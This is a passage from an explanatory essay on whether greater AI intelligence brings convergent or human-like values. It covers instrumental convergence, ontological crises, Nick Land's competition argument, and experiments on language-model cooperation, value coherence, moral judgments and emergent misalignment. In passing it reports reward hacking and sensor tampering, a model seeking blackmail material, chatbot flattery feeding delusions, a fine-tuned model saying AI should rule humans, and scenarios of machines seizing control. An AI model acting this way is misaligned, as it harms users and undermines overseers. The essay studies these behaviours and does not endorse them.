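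The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent in his model likes absolute power at least as much as anything else, and likes nearly absolute power almost as much. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts most about a machine that has a good chance of taking over the world, and much less about one in a world like the present, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is risky.

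Power doesn't always come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody minds. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, so the pursuit of the same means is most dangerous when agents' final goals differ. Tarsney also leaves open whether real machines will have anything like random goals, since their training might make them dislike seeking power or give them goals that people share.

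### What training can reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, a reward function scores them, and training makes the program more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Dung regards this as an existing example of orthogonality, because developers can train a program to excel at maximising more or less any reward function. Even a large model capable of very sophisticated processing can learn to maximise a video game score. Some programs have become very good at something nobody wanted, such as collecting points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended.

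The program can learn from rewards only if it receives them often enough. Suppose it gets a reward only after pressing the right one of four buttons twenty times in a row. If it presses at random, it will succeed about once in a trillion attempts, and until then it learns nothing about which presses were right. A developer would have to reward partial success.

A program's final goal can differ from what its reward function rewards, although Dung suggests that the reward function determines that goal, in a loose sense of "goal" that describes patterns of behaviour. A program rewarded for collecting a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the screen may learn only to run to the right, and run past the coin when someone moves it. Different rewards could also produce the same goal. A program trained on a thousand tasks that all began with earning money might come to want money for its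 own sake, as some people do.

Dung leaves open whether a program could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks no matter what it was rewarded for. A machine rewarded for counting all the grains of sand on Earth would need to understand engineering and negotiate with governments. But its count would hardly increase until it had learned most of these skills, so it might be rewarded too rarely to learn them. If broad competence requires training on many different tasks, it may be much easier to combine with some goals than with others.

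Developers of language models avoid this problem by first training the model to predict human writing, then using reinforcement learning to make its answers more useful. The model gets most of its knowledge and its broad competence from human writing, so it may pick up people's values from it too.

### Values as a guide to what matters

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that this is why the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. He begins with the difficulty of deciding what to think about. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, chess has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, too many for any machine to examine. Real life has far more possibilities, so an intelligent agent has to ignore nearly all of them.

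According to Heylighen, values let animals act without first working out the consequences. An animal spits out a bitter berry without investigating whether it is poisonous, because natural selection has given it a dislike of bitterness that usually keeps it safe. Language models learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and this includes what people find acceptable. If someone asks a model to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, it won't suggest using human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

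Heylighen is right that a capable agent needs a way of ignoring most possibilities, but that filter doesn't have to contain human values. A chess program examines only a tiny fraction of the possible games, concentrating on moves that seem likely to help it win. An agent whose goal is to count grains of sand could similarly learn to notice whatever affected its count.

Human writing is also a mixed source of values, so a step can be plausible to a model without being ethical. That writing includes crime novels and histories of massacres, and the most plausible next line for a murderer in a novel may be murderous. Heylighen himself says that a model trying to keep a user from being fired might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and that developers need safeguards against this.

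His argument still gives a good reason to expect language models to share many human values, at least in how they usually respond. But those values would come from their training material, and developers could train an equally intelligent model on different material. Researchers can measure how closely the models' values resemble ours.

### When a goal's concepts disappear

Learning can also change a goal by replacing the concepts used to state it. An agent's ontology is the set of things its model of the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them.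 The agent no longer knows which states of the world satisfy its goal, so it can't plan.

The programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which mean the same thing to the agent under any theory of physics. But then the agent might tamper with the sensor, as AIXI might tamper with its counting device. De Blanc instead looks for a way to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, so that the agent can keep using its original goal.

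A good translation lets each model reproduce the other's predictions. To predict what an action will do, the agent can translate its present state from the new model into the old one, predict the result there, and translate the answer back. That answer should be as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction, and the same should be true in the other direction. Both models should also give the same predictions of what the agent will see. De Blanc adds up the mismatches and uses a computer to search for the translation with the smallest total.

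He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten searches was:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| **1 (left end)** | 1 (left end) |
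| **2** | 2 |
| **3** | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| **4** | 3 |
| **5 (right end)** | 4 (right end) |

The agent therefore goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. But suppose its goal had been to stand in the old place 3, which was both third from the left and next to the right end. In the longer corridor, these are two different places. Under this translation, the new place 4 fully satisfies the goal and the new place 3 only about half satisfies it, so the agent stands in place 4, next to the right end. Someone who had cared about being third from the left would think the agent had made a mistake, and the old goal doesn't determine which of them is right.

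De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. Even a perfect method wouldn't make agents agree. If one agent wants a region to be as hot as possible and another wants it as cold as possible, they will still want opposite things after both adopt quantum physics and translate their goals in the same way. A change of ontology can eliminate some goals, such as pleasing a ghost, if the better model contains nothing like a ghost, but it leaves a great many others possible.

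### Goals that move without meeting

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that some parts of an agent are "oblique", meaning that they change with intelligence but don't all converge. In her view, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that converge as it gets more intelligent and values that stay the same. She rejects two extreme views. One is that an agent's values are independent of its intelligence. The other, which she calls the Diagonality Thesis, is that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

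Her example is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Some of these statements can never be proved or refuted, and the algorithm's probabilities for them could end up anywhere. But these probabilities don't stay where they began, because the algorithm keeps adjusting them to fit its other beliefs. Taylor thinks an agent's values may behave similarly.

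Taylor also argues that we can't always separate an agent's values from its beliefs by watching what it does. Suppose Alice thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 to her if it rains and −2 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 3. Beth thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine, but gives half as much weight as Alice does to everything that happens in the rain. For her, the umbrella's expected value is 2/3 × 4 − 1/3 × 2 = 2. Both take it, and they will make the same choice in every similar case, although they differ in both their beliefs and their values. Taylor doubts that values will be a separate component that stays the same when learning changes beliefs.

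She gives more weight to the limits on what an agent can compute. A weak agent can't calculate expected values for a complicated world, so its preferences will probably be inconsistent. A stronger agent can remove more of the inconsistencies and has a reason to do so if others might exploit them. Intelligence therefore constrains the form of an agent's preferences much more than their content, since opposite preferences can be equally consistent.

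Changes of ontology are a more direct problem for Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that a goal need pose no difficulty for an agent beyond the difficulty of achieving it. Taylor thinks that fitting an old goal to a new ontology usually distorts it, as in the longer corridor. She suggests that paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly human intelligence and less natural above it. An example of the opposite kind, from the discussion below the post, is that animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do.

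These arguments make it doubtful that a machine's goals would stay exactly the same while its understanding of the world changed completely, but they don't show what the goals would become. Taylor suspects that the truth is close to the Diagonality Thesis, but isn't sure what "close" means here. One commenter objected that getting a machine's values right would matter as much as ever if superintelligent machines could end up with different values and only some of these were acceptable to us. Taylor replied that people would have less influence, because whatever values they gave the machine would change in translation. That would make the designers' task harder, but their choices could still affect the result.

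### Competition and the goal of intelligence

Taylor credits many of her ideas to the British philosopher Nick Land, who does think there is a diagonal and that it leads toward intelligence itself. Agents begin by wanting resources, security and greater ability as means to other ends, but in his view competition gradually turns these means into ends.

Land's defenders argue that a machine that wants paperclips has to preserve its concept of a paperclip through every change in its model of the world. A machine that wants to become more intelligent doesn't have to do this, because whatever improves its thinking already serves its goal. They conclude that it will grow a little faster than its rivals, and that machines like it will eventually control nearly everything.

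The strength of this effect depends on how much the extra work slows a machine's growth. Suppose a machine that values intelligence and a paperclip-maker start with equal resources, and the first machine's resources grow by 2 per cent a year. If the paperclip-maker's grow by 1 per cent, its rival will have about 19,000 times as much after a thousand years. If they grow by 1.9 per cent, its rival will have less than three times as much.

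An agent that doesn't value intelligence for its own sake may well be at only a small disadvantage, because it can still pursue intelligence as a means. A paperclip-maker can work out that it will make more paperclips in the end if it first becomes as intelligent as possible. Until it starts using its resources to make paperclips, it can behave almost exactly like a machine that values intelligence for its own sake, and competition can select only for differences that affect what the machines do.

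The defenders answer that behaving alike for a while isn't enough. A goal also has to survive the machine's reflection and repeated changes in its ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, and they think the goal of intelligence would survive these better. But "intelligence" may also need translating when the ontology changes. A machine could get better at proving theorems or at predicting the weather, and when it can't do both, its goal has to determine which improvement counts for more. A machine that values intelligence for its own sake also has a reason to keep improving its mind after the improvements start using more resources than they bring in. The paperclip-maker can stop at that point and spend the resources on defence. Competition favours whatever survives and spreads, and bacteria show that this doesn't require much intelligence.

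A machine might also win before competition has had time to select among goals. If a paperclip-maker got far enough ahead to disarm every rival, it would no longer matter that another goal was slightly more competitive. Land's defenders reply that staying in control would be difficult and endless, because the winner would have to repair itself, deal with unexpected dangers and prevent its own descendants from turning against it. They point out that Rome and the British Empire dominated much of the world they knew and still declined.

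Those empires relied on generations of people who wanted different things, whereas a machine might be able to copy itself exactly and check the copies for errors. Nobody knows whether it could keep doing this for millions of years. But even if staying in control requires more and more intelligence, the machine can acquire it to protect its paperclips, so the difficulty of the task doesn't show that the machine must come to value intelligence for its own sake.

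Land's argument also depends on machines competing mainly with each other. At present, people decide which AI systems to keep, and Heylighen expects this to make the systems submissive, even to the point of flattery. He thinks many animals want to dominate others because their ancestors had to compete for food and other resources, whereas AI systems succeed by being useful to people. His prediction is sensible while people do the choosing, but his argument would no longer apply if machines began to compete for resources without human selection. What pleases users also isn't always good for them, and Heylighen notes that chatbots have encouraged some people's delusions by agreeing with them.

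Land's defenders accept that even if competition made every powerful machine value intelligence above everything else, the machines would not have converged on human morality. Such a machine might value human minds as a means to greater intelligence, but it could probably build better minds from the same materials. People living on land that a machine wanted for computers would be no safer than if it wanted the land for paperclips.

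## Do more capable AI models cooperate more or share values?

Researchers can test some of these predictions on existing AI systems. Language models come in many sizes, and developers can have a model answer immediately or reason at length first. If better reasoning led agents to cooperate, or greater ability led them to the same values, comparisons between weaker and stronger models might show it.

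The studies mainly measure ability by a model's size and by whether it reasons. Size is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model reasons if it works through a problem in writing before answering. Larger models and reasoning models usually do better at mathematics and planning, though neither measure is quite what Bostrom means by intelligence.

### Reasoning and generosity

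Experiments on cooperation often use a public goods game, which is like a prisoner's dilemma with more players. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which each of four players either keeps some points or puts them into a shared pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. Suppose each player starts with 10 points. If everyone contributes, they get 20 each, and if nobody does, they keep 10 each. But if one player keeps 10 while the other three contribute, that player ends up with 25 and the contributors get only 15. A player gets back only half a point for each point contributed, so each player always ends up with more by keeping the points.

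Li and Shirado had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally answers at once, play a single round of this game in each of 100 trials per condition. When it answered at once, it contributed in 96 per cent of trials. When they made it break the decision into five or six steps first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60 per cent. With fifteen steps, it contributed in only 33 per cent of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by about 58 per cent.

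They then compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. They added the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum with another who has no say. There were 100 trials of each game, and the first figure in each cell is for the model without reasoning:

| | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game | Share given away in dictator game |
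|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: GPT-4o, then o1** | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 | 50%, then 42% |
| **Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Flash Thinking** | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 | 47%, then 30% |
| **DeepSeek: V3, then R1** | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 | 49%, then 28% |
| **Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then with extended thinking** | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 | 41%, then 32% |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every pair, but the effect varied greatly. Claude with reasoning cooperated in 96 prisoner's dilemmas, while DeepSeek's V3 without reasoning cooperated in 3. So how a company trains its model can affect cooperation much more than whether the model reasons.

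Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. In one game, a player could pay to punish someone who had mistreated a third person. GPT-4o did so in 98 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59, but reasoning made the DeepSeek and Claude models slightly more willing to punish in this game.

As in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, good reasoning favours keeping the points only if the player doesn't care what the others get. The results therefore suggest that the reasoning models were better at pursuing their own points, but not that reasoning gave them that aim. In one trial, the last of the reasoning steps GPT-4o drew up for itself was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which made a selfish conclusion almost certain.

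It is less clear why a model would try to maximise its own points. One plausible explanation is that textbooks present these games as exercises in maximising a player's payoff, and developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct solutions to exercises. A model might then treat the game as a problem with a right answer, and might not act the same way when dividing real work with a colleague.

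### When the game repeats

Better reasoning should make a selfish player less cooperative in a game played once, but it may make the same player more cooperative in a repeated game. If the players will meet again, cooperation can benefit even a selfish player who gives later rounds enough weight, and a player who considers only the present round will miss this.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a game with seven AI players and fifteen rounds. In each round, every player got 20 tokens, chose one of two groups, and decided how many tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members shared it equally. In one of the groups, members also got 20 extra tokens to reward or punish each other with. Spending one token gave another member one token or took three away. If everybody joined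 this group, contributed everything and kept their extra tokens, each player would get 52 tokens a round. If they contributed nothing instead, each would get 40.

The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on people:

| | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of contributions that were 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | Close to 0% by the end |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 0% |
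| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 0% |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 14.3 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning effort** | 12.6 | 30% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which all contributed less than the ordinary models. Within o3-mini, though, more reasoning went with higher contributions. The o3-mini players' average payoff still fell from 43.7 tokens a round at low effort to 37.0 at high effort, which is less than they would have got if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. As their effort increased, they punished more often relative to rewarding, and each punishment destroyed four tokens. This pattern is tentative, because the researchers could afford only one run of o3-mini at high effort and one of o1-preview, compared with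 five of each of the others.

The prompts described the rules without telling the models what to aim for. In explaining their decisions, models that became more cooperative over time gave cooperative arguments much more often than models that drifted towards defection. The models that became more cooperative also appealed to self-interest. Llama's reasons for one contribution of 20 tokens included its own payoff and the hope of influencing who would reward or punish it. o1-mini's explanation for contributing nothing was that this would maximise its own payoff in a group without punishment. Both explanations mention the model's own payoff, but Llama's takes more account of how others might respond. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories.

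Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play a repeated game in groups of four for ten rounds. Groups made up only of GPT-4o players finished with an average of 3,932 points, and groups made up only of o1 players with 740. In mixed groups, o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players whose contributions they shared, but the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned overall. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o cooperated less and o1 cooperated somewhat more.

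Li and Shirado deliberately didn't tell the models that the game would repeat, only that future interactions were uncertain, to stop them from relying on what they had read about repeated games. A model that didn't know it would meet the others again had little reason to seek their goodwill. The o1 players' choices were therefore not necessarily a failure of selfish reasoning, even though they could all have been much richer. The experiment mainly measured how the players reacted to each other's past choices.

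In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, the models did know that there were rounds, but the players' labels changed each time, so a player could punish another within a round but could not recognise it in the next. A better test of foresight would tell reasoning and ordinary models the exact chance of another round, and vary that chance from well below the level at which cooperation becomes the better choice for a selfish player to well above it. A selfish but far-sighted model should start to cooperate near that level. The models in both studies also date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

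### Intelligence and cooperation in people

In an experiment on people, higher intelligence led to more cooperation, the opposite of the results for reasoning models. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, formed groups with higher or lower intelligence scores that were otherwise very similar. Participants played repeated games within their own group, and each game ended at random, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Intelligence had a large positive effect on cooperation in the long run, while the effects of agreeableness and conscientiousness faded.

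The payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma explain why a clever selfish player would cooperate. Two cooperators got 48 each and two defectors got 25 each, while a lone defector got 50 and the player it exploited got 12. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gained a player 2 in that round. If the other player then defected for ever, the first player would lose 23 in every later round. With these payoffs, cooperation is the better choice as long as the next round counts for at least 8 per cent as much as the present one.

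Most students can work this out, so Proto and colleagues looked for the difference partly in how consistently people carry out a strategy. They drew on research about people who can repeat an instruction but fail to follow it. In one task, participants saw pairs of letters and numbers and had to read out any letter on the right, until a minus sign signalled a switch to the left. Those with lower intelligence scores tended to ignore the sign. Similarly, a player who has decided to cooperate may still take the extra 2.

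If this explanation is right, intelligence should matter less in games where players can't make a short-run gain by failing to cooperate. In a stag hunt, for example, a player who abandons the joint hunt loses immediately. Consistent with this, intelligence had a strong effect in games where a short-run gain led to a long-run loss.

Intelligent people could behave this way without having kinder goals. They cooperated more in a game where cooperating earned players more, and the participants' agreeableness, which is closer to kindness than intelligence is, made only a temporary difference. The human and AI results may even both arise because better reasoners come closer to maximising the payoffs they are considering. Li and Shirado's models had little reason to consider later rounds, whereas the human players knew that later rounds were likely.

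Other human results don't fit this explanation as well. Proto and colleagues mention an earlier trust game, played only once, in which first movers with higher IQ scores handed over more money. Second movers with higher scores gave back more when the first mover had been generous and less when the first mover had been mean, whereas a purely selfish player would have returned nothing in either case. The players may have been following habits they learned growing up among people who remember favours.

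The effect also depends on whom people think they are playing. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, and this reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The more intelligent players trusted their partners less when those partners were less intelligent. This is some reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cooperate with humans for the same reasons that intelligent students cooperate with each other.

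### Fitting a utility function to a language model

A model could cooperate for many reasons, so some researchers ask about its values more directly. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, using 510 outcomes from 30 categories, such as global politics and religion. They then fitted a utility function to its answers.

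Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, follows the same method and explains how the fitting works. Each outcome x gets a utility with an average, μ(x), and a variance, σ²(x), because a language model may answer differently when someone repeats a question. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. Suppose clean water for a village has an average utility of 1 and a new stadium has an average of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The denominator is 1, so the formula predicts that the model will choose the water with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If no set of numbers fits well, the choices don't form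 a consistent ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models got larger, and concluded that larger models have more coherent values. They also reported that larger models' utilities were more similar to each other. These findings seem to somewhat support the convergence claim.

Autenrieth found that one model, GPT-5.1, was very consistent. He had it choose between every pair from 144 descriptions of teaching, ten times each, and the utilities fitted to its choices predicted its usual choice in 93 per cent of pairs. Only 0.22 per cent of the sets of three that he checked were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. But the model diverged from a panel of up to 23 experts on questions that divided the experts themselves, where consistency alone could not determine which side to take. One such question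 was whether an AI tutor should give emotional support.

### Testing the same values on new cases

A ranking can fit one set of questions well but stop fitting when the questions change slightly. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by writing stronger and weaker versions of statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For example, a model that prefers cleaning most of the pollution from a river to building a library should prefer cleaning up all of it at least as strongly.

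They ended up with 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 other statements, twenty times each. This gave 3,000 curves for each model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's statement as that statement became more attractive. A curve passed only if it never went down. For example, a curve would fail if the model chose the fourth version in 50 per cent of trials and the fifth in 45 per cent, even if the rest of the curve rose steadily.

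The best result was 80.1 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, and the average across sixteen configurations was 59.5 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, from smallest to largest, the shares of curves that passed were:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 60.0 per cent, higher than either version of GPT-5.4. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply increase with size. Reasoning made a bigger difference than size in the GPT-5.4 family, though it slightly lowered GLM-4.5's scores.

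When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they agreed with the intended order about 97 per cent of the time, so the failures weren't due to confusion about which version was better. The models were also sensitive to the improvements, since most curves rose overall and a smooth upward curve usually fitted the data well. They therefore had preferences, but these did not combine into the exact ranking that a utility function needs.

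The test is harsh on small dips but passes a completely flat curve, because such a curve never goes down. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1 per cent of its curves but had a statistically reliable trend on only 58.0 per cent, so at least a fifth of its curves passed without such a trend. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised scores but reduced the share of curves with a reliable trend. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models making all-or-nothing choices, which leave less room for a dip.

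Mazeika and colleagues' finding can still hold in a weaker form under this test. A person might reliably prefer a holiday to a visit to the dentist but be erratic about whether a slightly better hotel is worth missing a concert. A utility function would fit that person's choices very well if the questions covered only holidays and dentists. Larger models may likewise have more consistent preferences between very different outcomes without being reliable about small differences. The effect of size is also hard to isolate in current models because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

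Coherence varied a lot by subject. With reasoning, an average of 89 per cent of the models' curves about life and species passed, but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom did. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people write about freedom and religion in conflicting ways and that models reproduce the conflict. If so, the models' values depend on how far the writers of their training material agree, and that agreement has little to do with reasoning.

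Short answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), Nair and Wang compared the choices models made in everyday dilemmas with the order in which the models presented arguments in longer answers. A model might choose honesty over privacy when it had to pick an action, then put privacy first when it discussed a similar case at length. The values shown in the two kinds of answer were only weakly correlated. The models were small, with about seven to nine billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

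### Agreement with human moral judgments

Other studies test whether more capable models agree more with people. They use the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The cases differ in nine factors, including the number of people, their age, whether they are crossing legally and whether some of the victims are pets.

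In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave such cases to 52 models. For each of nine factors, they calculated its average effect on each model's choices. If a model saved the young group in 70 per cent of cases and the elderly group in 30 per cent, age would have a score of 0.4. They measured a model's distance from human judgment as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between its nine scores and people's scores.

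Among models whose size is public, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance from people. But newer versions were not reliably closer. The distance doubled from 0.8 for Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters to 1.6 for Llama 3.1 of the same size.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended this to 75 configurations ranging from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, using published estimates where companies don't disclose their models' sizes. The distance between models' judgments and people's was proportional to model size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21 per cent closer to people. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained about half the variation in distance. Reasoning models were closer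 still, especially among the small ones.

A model can be closer to people in this sense without being more moral. On average, the human participants favoured saving high-status people over low-status people, and fit people over unfit people. A model that showed neither preference would score as further from human judgment, though many people would think better of it. Several models also gave some factors much more weight than people do. GPT-4, for example, saved the larger group almost every time. Takemoto adds that participants came mostly from Western countries, so a model could be close to this average and far from the judgments of people elsewhere.

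*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tests models on two parts of utilitarian thinking: caring about strangers as much as about those close to us, and being willing to harm some people for the greater good. It reports that most models strongly endorsed the first and strongly rejected the second, a combination that matched neither ordinary people's views nor any of the moral theories it considered. Larger models' views were closer to ordinary people's, mainly because small models were so extreme about helping strangers.

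### Ability or training?

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, think more capable models agree more with human moral judgments largely because of safety training, not ability itself. Companies pay people to rate answers, train models to give the kind of answers the raters approve of, and test for harmful behaviour before release. On this account, a capable model without that training would agree less with human moral judgments.

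This is plausible, but Myers and Everett support it by citing how developers train their models, not with a new experiment. Takemoto's results support it only weakly. If improvements in safety training were responsible, newer models might be closer to people, but he found no sign of this once he took size into account. However, 95 per cent of his models came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period in which to detect such a change. He also chose models trained to follow instructions wherever he could, because models without that training often give unusable answers. Since nearly all his models had it, comparing them can't show what effect size would have without it.

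Researchers would need to start with models of several sizes before any safety training to separate the two causes. They could ask each model the same moral questions before and after giving them all the same safety training. If larger models' answers were closer to people's even before the training, the training wouldn't be the whole explanation. If the effect of size appeared only afterwards, Myers and Everett would be largely right, although greater ability might still help a model learn more from the same training. Training copies of each model towards bad values would also be useful. If the largest models learned those just as readily, ability would be helping them learn whatever they were taught.

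Some studies have made part of this comparison. Nair and Wang tested five models before and after such training, with three worked examples to help the untrained versions answer properly. Training made the models' values modestly more consistent, but the models were too similar in size to show much about scale. Ajayi and colleagues included a version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text. Of its curves, 10.1 per cent passed, compared with 79.5 per cent for the finished model without reasoning. The method may explain part of this gap, because they had to read the first model's preferences from the exact probabilities it gave to possible answers. Exact probabilities rarely tie, so tiny dips that twenty trials would hide can count as failures. By the measure that tolerates small dips, the two versions were about equally coherent.

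Even if size alone brought models closer to human judgments, a defender of the orthogonality thesis would not be surprised. Before safety training, a language model learns to predict what people write, and larger models are better at it. Such a model can match human judgments about which passengers to save by predicting what a person would answer, and the sand-counter could do the same without caring about the answer.

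### Changing a model's conduct while keeping its abilities

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, shows more directly how much a model's conduct can change while its abilities stay much the same. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The examples contained no discussion of ethics. Yet when asked about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised tyrants, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should rule over humans. On a set of questions the researchers selected, it gave such answers about a fifth of the time, while the original model never did.

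The new model could still write programs and converse fluently. This counts against the strong form of Railton's suggestion, that moral responsiveness might be hard to remove from an intelligent machine without seriously damaging its other abilities. A few thousand examples, a tiny amount compared with the text from which a model learns its general knowledge, were enough to change the model's conduct a good deal.

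The experiment also suggests that a model's values are connected, because training a model to write insecure code changed more than its code. One explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who secretly sabotage others' work tend to be malicious in other ways, so training it towards one kind of bad behaviour led to other kinds too. The control experiment fits this explanation. The same kind of code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

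So a developer may not be able to choose a language model's values one by one, although Bostrom's two axes might suggest otherwise. Any such limit comes from how these models learn, and it could help people as well as harm them, because training on a few good habits might strengthen others. But the model's alarming answers don't show that it had acquired a final goal of harming people. Most of its answers remained acceptable, and an agent with such a goal would presumably have tried to hide it.

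### How much models can tell us about other minds

Agreement among seventy-five configurations of language models is weaker evidence than agreement among seventy-five independent sources would be. The models belong to a few families, they learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and companies train them in similar ways to please similar customers. When larger models agree more with each other, they may simply have learned more accurately from the same material. Takemoto leaves open whether his larger models are converging on a profile that reflects their training data or are becoming more consistent.

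The convergence claim is about agents that start with different values. To test it, researchers would have to train models on very different material, for very different purposes, and check whether their values grew closer as they became more capable. One group might learn from records in which cruelty was normal and admired, and another from records in which it was unthinkable. If the two groups grew more alike with scale, even though nothing in their training favoured the same outcome, that would be surprising and important evidence for convergence. None of these studies runs such a test, and agreement among current models doesn't provide this evidence when their training sources already agree.

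The bad behaviour in these experiments is also limited evidence against convergence, because no experiment on present models can exclude a change at some much higher level of ability. A defender of convergence can reply that o1 was far from superintelligent, and that a person who has just learned some game theory may be more selfish than either a child or a wise adult. But a defender who replies this way can't cite present models as support, because the reply depends on a reversal that those models don't show.

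Well-behaved models are some evidence that later models will behave well too, if developers train them on similar data with similar methods, but they don't rule out a capable model that behaves badly. The studies are much weaker evidence about systems that learn mainly by competing with each other, or from rewards that have little to do with what people write.

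## Can an AI derive what it ought to do from human preferences?

If intelligence doesn't bring good goals, the people who build a machine have to supply them. Nobody knows how to write down everything that matters to people, so many researchers would rather have the machine learn it by observation. It would observe what people do, work out what they want, combine different people's wants into one ranking, and act on the result. The machine would be deriving instructions for itself from facts about people, which is the kind of step Hume thought needed explaining. At each stage, though, someone has to make a value judgement that the facts don't settle.

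### From behaviour to preferences

Reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program instead observes a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The reward function here is a set of scores that represents what the person wants.

The program has to assume something about how people's preferences lead to their actions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses what she prefers.

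Suppose Rosa chooses tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time. The formula fits if tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee and β is 1. It fits equally well if tea is worth 1 less and β is −1, which would mean that she tends to pick what she likes less. Researchers sensibly assume that β is positive, but they don't infer this from her choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that this problem is general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns her wants into actions and includes her skills, biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy, meaning what she does in every situation. They assume, in the machine's favor, that it already knows the whole policy, and ask which combinations of planner and reward function could have produced it.

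Suppose Rosa takes an umbrella when it is raining and leaves it at home when it is dry. At least three accounts fit:

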